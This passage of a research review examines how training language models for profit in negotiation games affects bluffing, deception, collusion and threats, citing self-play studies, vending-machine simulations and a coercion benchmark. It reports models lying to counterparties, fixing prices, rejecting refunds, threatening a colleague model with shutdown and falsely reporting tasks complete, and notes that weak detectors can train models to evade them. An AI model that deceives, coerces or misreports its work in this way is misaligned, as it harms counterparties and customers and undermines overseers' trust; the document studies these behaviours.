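Losing deals can also undo hard bargaining that did not come from training for profit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports an experiment with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, which first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself and then trained for profit against GPT-4.1. Their prompt already recommended aggressive openings and pressure tactics, so any such behaviour was at least partly instructed.

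Imitation roughly doubled the models' surplus shares in most conditions, but many models then closed fewer deals. The 14-billion-parameter seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 99%, but the seller's surplus share returned to 40%, about where it had started.

Becoming softer made sense for this seller. The highest surplus share the paper reports for imitation-trained sellers in any price range is 68%, and even at that share, a seller that closes 49% of deals averages only 34% of the surplus. The untrained seller averaged 38%, and the average after reinforcement learning was about 40%.

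Training for profit made the 8-billion-parameter buyer less profitable, which is harder to explain. After imitation training, it closed a deal in about 70% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and took 41% of the surplus in those deals, or an average of 28% across all negotiations. After reinforcement learning, it took only 20% of the surplus in each deal, so it would have earned less even if it had closed every one.

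The paper attributes the softening to a reward that gave nothing for walking away, which favoured closing a deal on almost any terms. But Liu and colleagues' reward also gave nothing for walking away, and it produced a much tougher buyer. Other features of the paper's reward may have mattered more. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points were for well-formed messages and consistent behaviour. A model also lost points if it refused an offer and later accepted a worse one, which made early refusals risky. The paper does not test these explanations separately.

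The paper's reward also gave a loss-making deal a score no lower than that of a failed negotiation. When the smaller model was selling to o3-mini and no beneficial deal was possible, it accepted a loss in 0.25% of negotiations after imitation and in 6.5% after reinforcement learning. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' −1 penalty almost eliminated offers over budget.

A tournament between five untrained models in the same paper helps explain why a hard opening need not prevent deals. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded faster than any of them. It closed 96% of the possible deals and took 77% of the surplus in them, both the highest among the five sellers. Deadlock is more likely when a negotiator opens high and then refuses to move, as the courteous Gemma seller did.

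### Which tactics did the reward produce?

These studies rewarded models for getting good terms and, in some cases, for staying within budget or following the message format. Low openings and slow concessions follow fairly directly from the goal of getting good terms. Firm language does not, yet in the Craigslist game it increased only once the model began training for profit. This is the clearest evidence here that a profit reward can encourage commitment language without explicitly rewarding it. The invented market prices came from imitation, and the cologne buyer's plea of a tight budget probably came from its prompt. The profit rewards discouraged neither.

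A phrase, such as an empty bluff, can become more common during training for profit without having earned any. The reward arrives only at the end of a negotiation, and standard GRPO then gives the same credit to every word the model wrote. If a buyer offers $30, says it can't go higher and gets the deal, the update reinforces both the offer and the claim, even if the offer alone would have been enough.

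None of the four studies separated the effect of the offers from the effect of the words. Researchers could do so by having a trained buyer make the same offers at the same times, with and without its false claims. For example, "I can go no higher than $30" would become "I offer $30". If sellers accepted just as often without the bluffs, a developer could remove them without costing the user money.

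## What changes when both sides are trained?

The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues went through a phase of deadlock before it learned to bargain well with a seller that never changed. If the seller had been learning too, the buyer would have had to keep adapting. In the main experiment on haggling, training both sides moved most prices towards the seller and reduced the number of deals.

### Two earlier experiments

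In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built small neural networks that divided books, hats and balls through free conversation. The full set of items was worth 10 points to each player, and a failed negotiation earned nothing. The networks first learned to imitate human conversations. One copy then practised against a fixed copy, with its score as the reward, which Lewis and colleagues call self-play. When they updated both copies, the messages drifted away from human language.

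Some versions also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages. The table shows how the agents did against people.

| Agent | Deal rate | Agent's points per deal | Agent's average, all games | Human's average, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
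| With planning | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| With both | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The agent with both additions closed 94% of negotiations against the fixed copy and averaged 8.3 points. People walked away far more often, so its average against them was slightly below that of the agent that only imitated people. It tended to repeat the same demand every turn, which worked better on the copy than on people.

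The agents also seemed to feign interest in things they did not want. In one game, an agent valued only the two hats. It asked for everything except the ball, then gave up four books as if making a concession, and got the full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues call this learned deception and mention numerous cases without giving a count. An agent that simply opens by asking for nearly everything would produce the same exchange.

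Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used the same game to train GPT-3.5 in both roles. They varied how far the players' goals conflicted by changing one number, λ, in the reward:

reward = own points + λ × other player's points

With λ = 1 the players share a goal. With λ = 0 each is rewarded only for its own points, and with λ = −1 each is also rewarded when the other does badly. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself and then learned to imitate the conversations that earned above-average rewards.

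With λ = 0, ten rounds of training raised the deal rate from 7% to 96% in self-play and from 13% to 77% with people. Scores in completed games with people did not improve, so the model had learned to reach agreements rather than to bargain harder.

The share of false or inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6%, and Liao and colleagues contrast this drop with the deception reported in 2017. But their measure combines lies about an item's value with impossible proposals and proposals that contradict what the players had just agreed. The untrained model made many plain mistakes, so the drop does not show that the model became more honest.

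With λ = −1, the model developed a private convention in which each copy submitted the items the other player should receive, rather than the items it should receive itself. Two copies could still reach valid agreements this way, but in early tests about 95% of games with people failed. A model can therefore improve against itself while learning conventions that don't work with other partners.

### Before training, knowing more did not help

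Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained language models to haggle over a price in the game where both sides make offers at the same time and trade at the midpoint. They varied who knew the other side's reservation price: both sides, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An uninformed side knew only the range that price came from. GPT-5.2 judged how honest each informed side had been about its own reservation price. On the 0-to-4 scale described earlier, scores below 2 mean a side made misleading claims or lied, and 4 means it helped the other side even to its own disadvantage.

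Five untrained models each played 320 games against themselves and reached a deal in at least 97.5% of them in every condition. The table shows the informed side's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero, and each model's overall honesty score.

| Model | Seller's share when only the seller knew | Buyer's share when only the buyer knew | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.23 |
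| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | about 1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | about 1.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | about 1.36 |

In these games, the informed side always got less than half of the surplus, although game theory predicts that it will get most of it. In the earlier example, a seller with a limit of $60 that knows the buyer's limit is $100 could insist on $99. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an extreme price and the informed side conceded towards it. A price on its own makes no factual claim that the other side could doubt.

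The honesty scores show that misleading claims were common before any training. In a game where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread wrote that it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold the loaf at that price.

### Training one side at a time

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for the training experiments, with its reasoning switched off. The reward was again the trained side's share of the surplus. They trained the model with GRPO and a related method, CISPO. GRPO stops reinforcing a word once its probability has changed too much in a single phase of training, while CISPO keeps learning from every word.

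In the first runs, only one side learned, and it knew both limits. The table compares each trained model with the original in that same condition.

| Trained side | Method | Change in its surplus share per deal | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | +45 points | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | +46 points | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +35 points | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +47 points | −0.72 |

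The seller trained with CISPO took 102.5% of the surplus on average, so the average price was above the buyer's reservation price. In the $100 and $60 example, that would be a price of $101. The buyer, an untrained copy of the model, lost money on the average deal and would have done better to walk away.

This seller also lost many sales. The deal rate fell by 28 percentage points with CISPO and by 13 with GRPO. Since the price only determines how the two sides split the surplus, joint surplus fell by the same proportion of what was available. The paper's profit figures for buyers and sellers imply larger losses. The two calculations should agree but don't, so it is safer to rely on the deal rate.

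Part of the change came from how the researchers turned profit into a training signal. They ranked the 16 attempts at each negotiation from worst to best, so the update depended on the order of the results, not how far apart they were. When they used the profits themselves, the GRPO buyer's gain shrank from 45 to 37 points and its drop in honesty shrank from 0.35 to 0.30. The CISPO buyer's drop in honesty halved.

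Training did not make the buyer harder to fool. When neither side knew the other's limit, the judge rated the trained buyer 0.11 points more trusting than the original on another scale from 0 to 4. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw this in about ten separate runs.

### Training one model for both sides

The researchers tested the shared model from the self-play runs against the original model in each role, and against itself. The table shows how much the seller's surplus share per deal changed, in percentage points, with GRPO first and CISPO second.

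| Who knew the other side's limit | Only the buyer trained | Only the seller trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −2.7 / −6.2 | +11.8 / +10.9 | +7.4 / +5.6 |
| Only the seller | −7.5 / −12.2 | +8.7 / +9.4 | +1.2 / −4.0 |
| Only the buyer | −0.6 / −4.8 | +23.1 / +24.2 | +18.8 / +21.5 |
| Neither | −4.5 / −8.7 | +17.8 / +27.4 | +15.3 / +22.5 |

The model learned to push the price down as a buyer and up as a seller, but it was better at pushing up. When it negotiated against itself, the seller usually gained. These results measure changes from the untrained model rather than final shares, so they do not show how uneven the split became.

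The buyer gained much less from self-play than from training against a fixed seller. When only the buyer knew both limits, a buyer trained against a fixed seller lowered the seller's share by about 45 points, while the buyer trained by self-play lowered it by less than 5, even against an untrained seller. The two tests used different sampling settings, but the difference is large. During self-play the seller was also getting tougher, so the buyer had less chance to practise on an easy opponent.

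Deals also became rarer. In the CISPO version, when only the buyer knew both limits, joint surplus fell from 90% to 83% of what was available. Counting failed negotiations, the seller gained 15 percentage points and the buyer lost 22. Training the model for profit therefore lowered its average share against itself, across the two roles, from 45% of the available surplus to about 42%.

The paper's main text reports that self-play lost up to 14% of the available joint surplus. The appendix instead attributes that figure to the trained seller facing an untrained buyer, and gives 8% for self-play in the same condition. By either figure, two-sided training was harmful in this experiment, but with CISPO it did less damage than training only the seller, which lost 28%.

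### Why self-play need not end in an even split

Nothing in this kind of training favours compromise. Each update increases one role's profit against the current version of the other, and the reward does not include the other side's losses.

Suppose the $60 seller always asks for $90. The $100 buyer's best reply is to bid $90, because a gain of $10 is better than nothing. If the buyer always bids $90, the seller's best reply is to ask for $90. The same is true at $70, or at any other price between the two limits. Once both sides have learned such a price, neither can gain by changing alone, so neither has an incentive to move back to $80, the midpoint.

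Deadlock can also be stable. If the seller always asks for $105 and the buyer always bids $55, neither can reach a profitable deal by changing only its own price. A learner facing a fixed seller can at least search for a price the seller will accept, but when both sides are learning, they can both harden their positions at once.

The roles also differ when one model plays both. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains models through self-play on simple games, keeps a separate average reward for each role because moving first or holding private information can give one role an advantage. In the haggling game, buyer and seller have different personas, and the model may have learned different habits for each from its original training data. Sellers played by Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same family, already got 60% of the surplus when neither side knew the other's limit. Self-play could increase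 such an advantage, although Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not test why the seller did better.

Models can also stop learning from self-play. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on two bargaining games that rewarded only winning: +1 for the player with the better result, −1 for the other and 0 for a draw. After a short period of exploration, nearly every training game ended the same way, and learning stalled because the rewards no longer differed. In one of the two bargaining games, the training reward had risen while the win rate against Gemini 2.0 fell.

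Wang and colleagues restarted learning by giving more weight to rare outcomes. In the resource-trading game, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average win rate against three outside models to 32%, compared with 17% to 21% for other self-play methods. A narrow win counts as much as a large one in these games, so they are more competitive than ordinary haggling, where both sides can profit.

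Training both models can also lead to poor results for both in other mixed-motive games. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs of models learned together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Both ended up betraying, for an average payoff of 1. When one model learned to influence how the other was learning, the outcome became very unequal, and the other model's payoff fell to 0.1.

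These results are consistent with the large gains in joint surplus that Liao and colleagues found. Their untrained model failed to agree in 93% of games, so it could gain a lot just by learning to close deals. They also trained it to imitate only above-average conversations, which excluded almost every failed negotiation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues started with a model that already closed most of its deals, so harder bargaining could prevent more of them.

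### Bland words, extreme offers

Self-play changed the offers much more visibly than the messages. In one published example, a buyer could pay up to $6.17 for a bag of salt and a seller could accept as little as $4.52. The untrained buyer opened with a polite offer at its limit, and they traded at $5.84. After self-play training with CISPO, the messages were almost the same, but the buyer opened more sensibly, at $5.50. The seller wrote that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00. They traded in the next round at $6.50, 33 cents more than the salt was worth to the buyer.

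Hua and colleagues trained a polite model whose messages still stated firm positions. The opening messages here stated none, so the number was the first sign of trouble.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports a close parallel. In its game, two players divide ten coins over several rounds. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

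The players earn the most together if they report their hands truthfully and give every coin to whoever values the coins more. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained by self-play for their own points reported their hands truthfully but then claimed all the coins. Each averaged 27.5 points per round, when cooperation would have earned 50. Claiming too much was safer here than in haggling, though, because it never caused a deal to fail.

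Lying appeared when Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a fixed opponent, GPT-OSS-120B. The trained model sometimes wrote, falsely, that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it, and the larger model accepted this. One possible reason for the difference is that the trained model could gain by misleading the fixed opponent, which still responded to messages, while a lie is useless against an opponent that claims every coin whatever it hears.

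The salt example also gives reason to doubt the honesty scores. The judge gave the trained seller 0, the score for an outright lie about its limit, while the untrained seller had received 2 for a very similar opening message. The trained seller may have lied in the second round, which the paper does not print. But the judge also saw the offers and may have treated an extreme asking price as dishonest in itself. If so, part of the measured fall in honesty reflects only harder bargaining.

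The buyer-only runs give another hint of this. The seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 in some conditions, although its weights had not changed. The seller may have responded to the tougher buyer with more misleading claims, or the judge may have scored the same kind of claim differently when the prices were different.

### Do profit and deception go together?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that profit-seeking in bargaining and deception are positively correlated. Their four single-role runs support this, since in each one the trained side earned more and its honesty score fell. The reward included no bonus or penalty for dishonesty.

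The untrained models do not show the same link. Their honesty scores ranged from 1.11 to 1.36, but their average profits were almost equal. This is weak evidence against the link, because a model that plays itself and closes nearly every deal must have an average profit close to 50% over both roles, however much it lies.

Comparing one role at a time is more informative. Among sellers that knew both limits, the two Claude models had the lowest honesty scores and also earned the least. Informed buyers showed no clear pattern. Each model faced a copy of itself, so a poor result could also reflect a tougher opponent.

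Self-play made the shared model less honest and less profitable on average, but lower honesty still seems partly linked to higher profit when the roles are examined separately. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's share per deal rose and its honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer did worse, and its honesty score showed no clear change with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO.

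Even so, the lies may not have produced the profit. Training changed the offers and the honesty scores together, and the salt example suggests that the offers accounted for much of the profit. In the bidding contests run by Ying and colleagues, all six models made false claims in more of their turns when explicitly permitted to deceive, but their win rates changed by at most 4 percentage points before the models had revised their instructions. Those starting figures have the inconsistencies described earlier, and the bidders rarely won anyway, but they are still a reason not to assume that more deception means more profit.

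The training results of Miceli-Barone and colleagues also come from a single 8-billion-parameter model and one judge model. The games were one-off, so neither side could remember a bad deal or refuse to trade again. With reasoning switched off, the model wrote only a short note on strategy before each offer. A stronger model that reasons at length might tell more convincing lies, or it might notice that its asking price was about to lose the sale. As a buyer, it would probably pay more than its own limit less often.

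## When do models make explicit threats?

Low openings, bluffs and false final offers are easy to find in haggling experiments, but explicit threats are rare in the published examples. They mostly come from models prompted to make them, such as the insulting, threatening seller that Liu and colleagues used to test their trained buyer. In one office simulation, however, four of six models threatened a co-worker's existence in about three-quarters of their conversations without being told to.

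Nobody knows exactly how rare threats are in haggling, because none of the haggling studies discussed so far reports a separate count. Hua and colleagues counted firm wording, Miceli-Barone and colleagues scored honesty, and Zhu and colleagues counted lies and published a reputation score that combines threats with other conduct. Zhou and colleagues did label threats separately, but only in bargaining over road space.

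### Is there anything to threaten with?

In a typical haggling game, a buyer can write a message, name a price, accept an offer or leave. None of these actions can make the seller worse off than having no deal. The two sides also never meet again, so the buyer can't punish the seller later.

Suppose the buyer in the $100 and $60 example could also post a bad review that would cost the seller $10. Without that threat, she has no reason to accept less than $60. If she believes the buyer will post the review unless she gives in, she is better off selling at $51 and losing $9 than refusing and losing $10. The threat has lowered her effective limit to $50, and the buyer gets more than the whole surplus. An ultimatum can't lower the limit of a seller who knows it, because she can refuse and lose nothing. But she may doubt the threat, since the buyer would gain nothing by posting the review after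 the sale had failed.

Models' lack of means to carry out threats can't be the only reason they rarely make them. They invent rival buyers and market prices that their games don't contain, and they could just as easily invent the power to post a bad review. Perhaps assistant training discourages threats more than bluffs, or perhaps the haggling that models have read contains more rival quotes than threats. Researchers could test how much the lack of means matters by running the same game with and without an action that costs the opponent money, and counting the threats in each version. None of the haggling studies discussed here did this.

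Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) describes a looser experiment in which agents did have the means to do harm. Emergence AI created five simulated worlds with ten agents in each. It forbade theft and violence but gave the agents tools for both. Claude agents that were peaceful on their own turned to intimidation and theft in mixed groups. The agents weren't negotiating, and the article gives no rates, but it suggests that a model's restraint can depend on the agents around it as well as the actions available to it.

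### Vending machines in a shared market

Businesses that share a market can threaten each other in more ways than a one-off buyer and seller can, such as by starting a price war, cutting off supplies or breaking an agreement. In *Robber Bots*, Soltes, Petersson and Jung (2026), from Harvard Business School and the testing company Andon Labs, studied 20 models that each ran a simulated vending machine for a year. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas, and had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and handle complaints. Some agents worked alone, and others shared a market in groups of four and could email their rivals. The researchers asked the agents to maximize profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

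*Robber Bots* describes examples of misconduct but doesn't measure how common it was. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, measured how often it occurred in a set of 2,583 emails between rivals, from 20 shared-market runs with 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails, and software checked factual claims against the simulator's records. In all, 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, collusion, manipulation or threats.

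| Conduct | Example | Share of emails between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| False factual claim | Misstating a past payment | 8.2% |
| Collusion | Proposing that rivals all charge $2.50 for standard items | about 2.6% |
| Manipulation or threat | Telling a rival with an empty machine that an overpriced offer is its only way to restock in time | about 1.8% |

The last row combines two categories, so emails labelled as threats made up less than 1.8% of the total. The true rate could be higher. The software moved emails with a materially false claim into the first row, which may therefore include some threats. In a check of 50 emails, the judge also caught only 57% of those that one of the researchers had marked as misconduct.

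### Lying, collusion and coercion

Many of the false claims between rivals may have been mistakes. About 85% concerned past payments or product transfers. Agents could have checked all 137 false payment claims against their bank records, and in 73% of cases the agent had read its record within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues had a judge read summaries of the senders' reasoning for 131 false-claim emails, and it found no clear intention to deceive in any of them. The summaries leave out much of the reasoning, so some of these claims may still have been deliberate.

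The agents' lies to suppliers look more like ordinary bargaining bluffs. Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", though it had bought from others, and won a 40% price cut, according to the website Claude World. It also quoted competitors' prices that appeared nowhere in the simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids too. Futurism notes that some suppliers also tried to exploit the agents and did not always act honestly.

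Agents also cheated customers who complained. They dismissed defects as normal product variation and made up company policies to avoid processing returns. Each agent paid for the text it generated, and some began to reject most refund requests without reviewing them, apparently to avoid paying for the reasoning. In its end-of-year review, Opus 4.6 listed refund avoidance as a strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. The email counts in the table exclude all these dealings with suppliers and customers.

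Collusion is a different offence, because the agents agree to it and customers pay higher prices. In one shared market, three agents formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate. When one of them found another selling below the agreed price, it called this a "declaration of war". The trade publication Vending Times reported that in a later test with three models, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Breaking a price-fixing agreement betrays the partner but may lower prices for customers.

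Soltes told the Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate and cited unpaid refunds and price-fixing as examples. The emails partly support this. Among the 87 emails that involved collusion, manipulation or threats and had reasoning to examine, the judge found a stated intention behind 33, mostly cases of collusion.

Coercion is the hardest of the three to identify between competitors, because cutting prices to take a rival's customers is normal business. Li and colleagues never count an agent's own pricing decisions as misconduct. They count an email as a threat only when it states a condition and a specific harm, as in "join our price floor or I'll undercut you until you close". They class the overpriced offer to a rival with an empty machine as manipulation, which fits the stricter meaning of a threat, because refusing the offer brings the rival no new harm.

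Opus 5's conduct towards its competitors shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a threat. Vending Times reports that it used discounts and pricing pressure against them, which need not involve a threat. It also tried to become a wholesaler. Selling stock to rivals isn't a threat either, but if they came to depend on that supply, Opus 5 could threaten to cut it off.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than earlier models and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models' behaviour.

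### When the pressure rises

Li and colleagues found that agents with little stock had 58% higher odds of sending an email that contained misconduct. In an exploratory breakdown, their odds of manipulation were about 8.6 times as high (plausible range 2.6 to 39), but collusion and threats, which the analysis combined, were no more common. These agents may have turned to guilt and false urgency because they needed their rivals' help and had little to threaten them with.

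An agent's odds of misconduct were also 65% higher if the same rival had recently sent it a misleading, collusive or coercive email. *CoffeeBench* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulation of six coffee businesses that trade with each other. It gave two competing roasters the same revenue target and varied the model running one of them. Whether misconduct occurred depended partly on which model an agent faced. A test with a single, well-behaved opponent could therefore miss misconduct that appears when rivals behave badly.

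The set-up can also put pressure on a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Andon Labs used a prompt that threatened to shut down underperforming agents, according to a web page titled *Andon Labs* that summarises Anthropic's account of the model.

### A co-worker who refuses

Brazilek, Chaudhary, Lu and Tidmarsh (2026) created Manager Coercion Bench at Compassion in Machine Learning, the research group that also runs its public leaderboard. The model under test works at a data analytics company and needs a colleague, Atlas, to do a small task such as tidying a spreadsheet or writing up meeting notes. In the scenario, nobody else can do the task, and Atlas will be shut down if it doesn't perform. Atlas, which is Claude Haiku 4.5 in nearly all versions, always politely declines.

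The tested model can then send Atlas another message, report the task as complete or report that it failed. In the standard version, it also labels each message on a nine-step scale of pressure, from reframing the task to threatening Atlas's existence. It has no instruction to apply pressure. Each model had 30 conversations per version of the test, three on each of ten tasks, and each conversation lasted up to 12 turns.

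In the standard version, the tested model is Atlas's peer and has no stated authority. The four models from other developers threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. In a later repeat of the test, the two Anthropic models did so in 1 of 60 conversations. The table also shows how often each model falsely reported success with and without an option to report failure.

| Model | How the pressure developed | False reports of success, no option to report failure | With the option |
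|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Rose steadily | at least 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rose steadily | at least 20 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Went from moderate pressure to threats within four turns | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reached a shutdown threat in nearly every conversation, then often returned to polite requests | None | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | Levelled off near step 3 | None | None |

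Giving models a way to admit failure almost eliminated the lies but did not reduce the coercion. This makes sense, because a model that can admit failure has less need to hide it with a false report, but it can still try a threat to avoid failing before it gives up.

Models made threats more often when given authority. When the researchers hid the pressure scale and called the tested model a peer, the four non-Anthropic models made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations (45%). When they called it a manager, the number rose to 166 of 240 (69%). Of the four, only Gemini showed no increase, and it already made threats in most conversations.

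The 45% for peers who could not see the scale is well below the 74% for peers who could. Showing models a list of options that ends in an existential threat may encourage threats, although the two figures come from different sets of conversations. In 10 of 30 conversations, DeepSeek's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and it tended to reach the top of the scale in those. It may have been playing the role it thought the test called for.

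Some of these messages may not be threats in the strict sense. Atlas faces shutdown anyway if it doesn't do the task, so a colleague who points this out is giving a warning. The message becomes a threat if the colleague says it will have Atlas shut down. A peer who says this without the authority to do it is probably bluffing.

The split between developers is large, but it comes from six models. Compassion in Machine Learning has since added four newer models to its leaderboard, Fable 5, Opus 5, Sol and Terra. The Anthropic models were also dealing with another Anthropic model. The researchers varied whether Atlas came from the tested model's own family only for Grok and Gemini, so the split could partly reflect Claude models treating a model from their own family more gently, if they recognised it.

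The split also doesn't mean that Anthropic's models behave better in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near the bottom of the pressure scale with Atlas, but it had the highest misconduct rate of the 13 models in the vending emails, at 38%, and much of that misconduct was price-fixing. A company that chose it for not making threats would still need to check for collusion.

### Would the same models threaten in a negotiation?

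Atlas is a poor stand-in for a seller because it has no price, makes no counteroffers and never gives in. The test therefore shows which models will make threats, but not whether threats win concessions. The vending agents negotiated with suppliers, but no one had trained them on the profit from those negotiations, and their emails to rivals were mostly not about dividing a surplus. Neither study can show how often a model negotiating a price would make threats, or how those threats would affect the deals.

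The importance of power may carry over to real negotiations, where negotiators often have more of it than models do in haggling games. A purchasing agent that places all of a supplier's orders could threaten to cancel them all over the price of one item. An agent that handles a company's reviews or complaints could use those in the same way. A developer who tested such an agent only in one-off price games would not see how it uses that power.

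Training for profit could then make threats more common. In the bad-review example, a buyer that gets the item for $51 takes 122.5% of the surplus, which would earn it 1.225 under the usual reward. The most it could earn from a seller who never sells at a loss is 1. No study discussed here has trained a negotiator in a game with an action like the bad review. A model that never tries a threat would have none to learn from, but a few threats in the example negotiations it first imitates might be enough for training to start reinforcing them, as low offers were for Hua and colleagues' small model.

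## Can a change in the reward remove these tactics?

A reward based on profit is the same however the model got its price, so a developer who objects to bluffs or threats could subtract a penalty each time the model uses one. How well this works depends on how much the tactic earns and how reliably the developer can detect it.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a negotiator that avoids a tactic closes a fraction p₀ of its deals and takes a share s₀ of the surplus in each, for an average of p₀s₀. With the tactic, its deal rate becomes p₁ and its share s₁. A detector catches the tactic with probability d. Each catch costs the model a penalty f, counted as a fraction of the surplus, whether or not the deal closes. A negotiator that uses the tactic now averages p₁s₁ − df, so the tactic stops paying when

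f > (p₁s₁ − p₀s₀) ÷ d

In the $100 and $60 example, an even split always closes and earns the buyer 0.5 of the surplus. If the buyer instead demands $68 and falsely calls it a final offer, it gets 80% of the surplus in the 75% of negotiations that close, for an average of 0.6. If the detector catches every false claim, any penalty above 0.1, or $4, makes the even split the better choice. If the model learns a politer wording that the detector catches only 20% of the time, the penalty must exceed 0.5, or $20, which is the buyer's full share of an even split.

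Detectors also flag innocent messages. If an honest negotiator triggers a false alarm with probability q, it loses qf on average, and the divisor in the formula becomes d − q.

| Bluffs caught | Honest negotiators flagged | Penalty needed (fraction of surplus) | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.10 | $4 |
| 57% | 0% | 0.18 | $7 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.50 | $20 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.00 | $40 |
| 20% | 20% | No penalty is enough | – |

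The 57% is the catch rate of the judge model that Li and colleagues used on the vending-machine emails.

A large penalty makes even rare false alarms harmful to honest buyers. At a penalty of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a buyer that truthfully states its limit loses 5% of the surplus on average, so it will learn to keep quiet unless the statement earns it more than that. This silence can hurt both sides. A seller who doesn't know that the buyer has only $68 may hold out for $75 and miss a sale that would have suited them both.

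Penalising bluffs with a weak detector can also train the model to evade it. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group contain a bluff and the detector catches every one, the equal penalties cancel out. If it catches only three, the update favours the other five, and the model becomes more likely to use their wording.

The easiest tactics to remove are those that gain the negotiator nothing. Liu and colleagues, for example, almost eliminated offers over budget with a penalty. A false claim that an offer is final may be nearly as easy to remove if stating the same price plainly would have worked as well, but the price would remain just as hard-line. In the salt example, the messages were bland and the asking price was extreme, so a penalty on aggressive wording would have changed nothing.

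### What can detect a bluff or a threat?

A buyer who writes "$68 is all I can spend" is telling the truth if its limit is $68 and lying if its limit is $100. A keyword list that includes "all I can spend" flags the message in both cases, so any penalty based on the list falls equally on the honest buyer and the lying one. Keyword lists are fast, easy to audit and suited to catching words a model should never use, but they are a poor test of honesty.

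A judge model can assess the meaning of a message, but it has no access to the buyer's limit unless someone supplies it. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared five automatic measures of deception with the ratings of 20 people, who read 60 conversations. The judge had the facts in every case.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | Main weakness |
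|---|---|---|
| Share of messages the judge calls deceptive | 0.67 | Misses deception by omission |
| Judge's rating of deceptiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 | Too lenient with hedged wording |
| Share of messages the judge calls false | 0.61 | Misses misleading but plausible framing |
| How much the listener's beliefs change | 0.74 | Counts corrected mistakes as well as new ones |
| How much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.79 | Depends on how trusting the listener is |

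For the last measure, which Abdulhai and colleagues call belief misalignment, a language model estimates what the listener believes about a list of facts:

belief misalignment = (false beliefs at the end − false beliefs at the start) ÷ number of messages from the speaker

If a buyer starts with one false belief about a house and ends with three after ten messages from the seller, the score is 0.2 before rescaling. This measure detected a case of hedging that two others missed. In that case, giving up carbohydrates boosted energy, but a nutritionist said that it could cause a short-term loss of energy and might help later. The judge found no falsehood and gave the lowest rating for deceptiveness, yet the patient was left misinformed. Such hedging could reduce a detector's catch rate without making the speaker more honest.

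The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between tasks. Of the four tasks that Abdulhai and colleagues used, the bargaining game Deal or No Deal had the highest share of messages that the judge called deceptive or false (about 40% for each), but the lowest belief misalignment.

Penalizing belief misalignment would cause a different problem in haggling, because it would discourage extreme opening offers as well as lies. A buyer that can pay $100 but opens at $20 may lead the seller to think its limit is $50. The buyer has made no claim, but the seller's belief is now further from the truth. The penalty would not apply to a true statement of the limit, provided the seller believed it.

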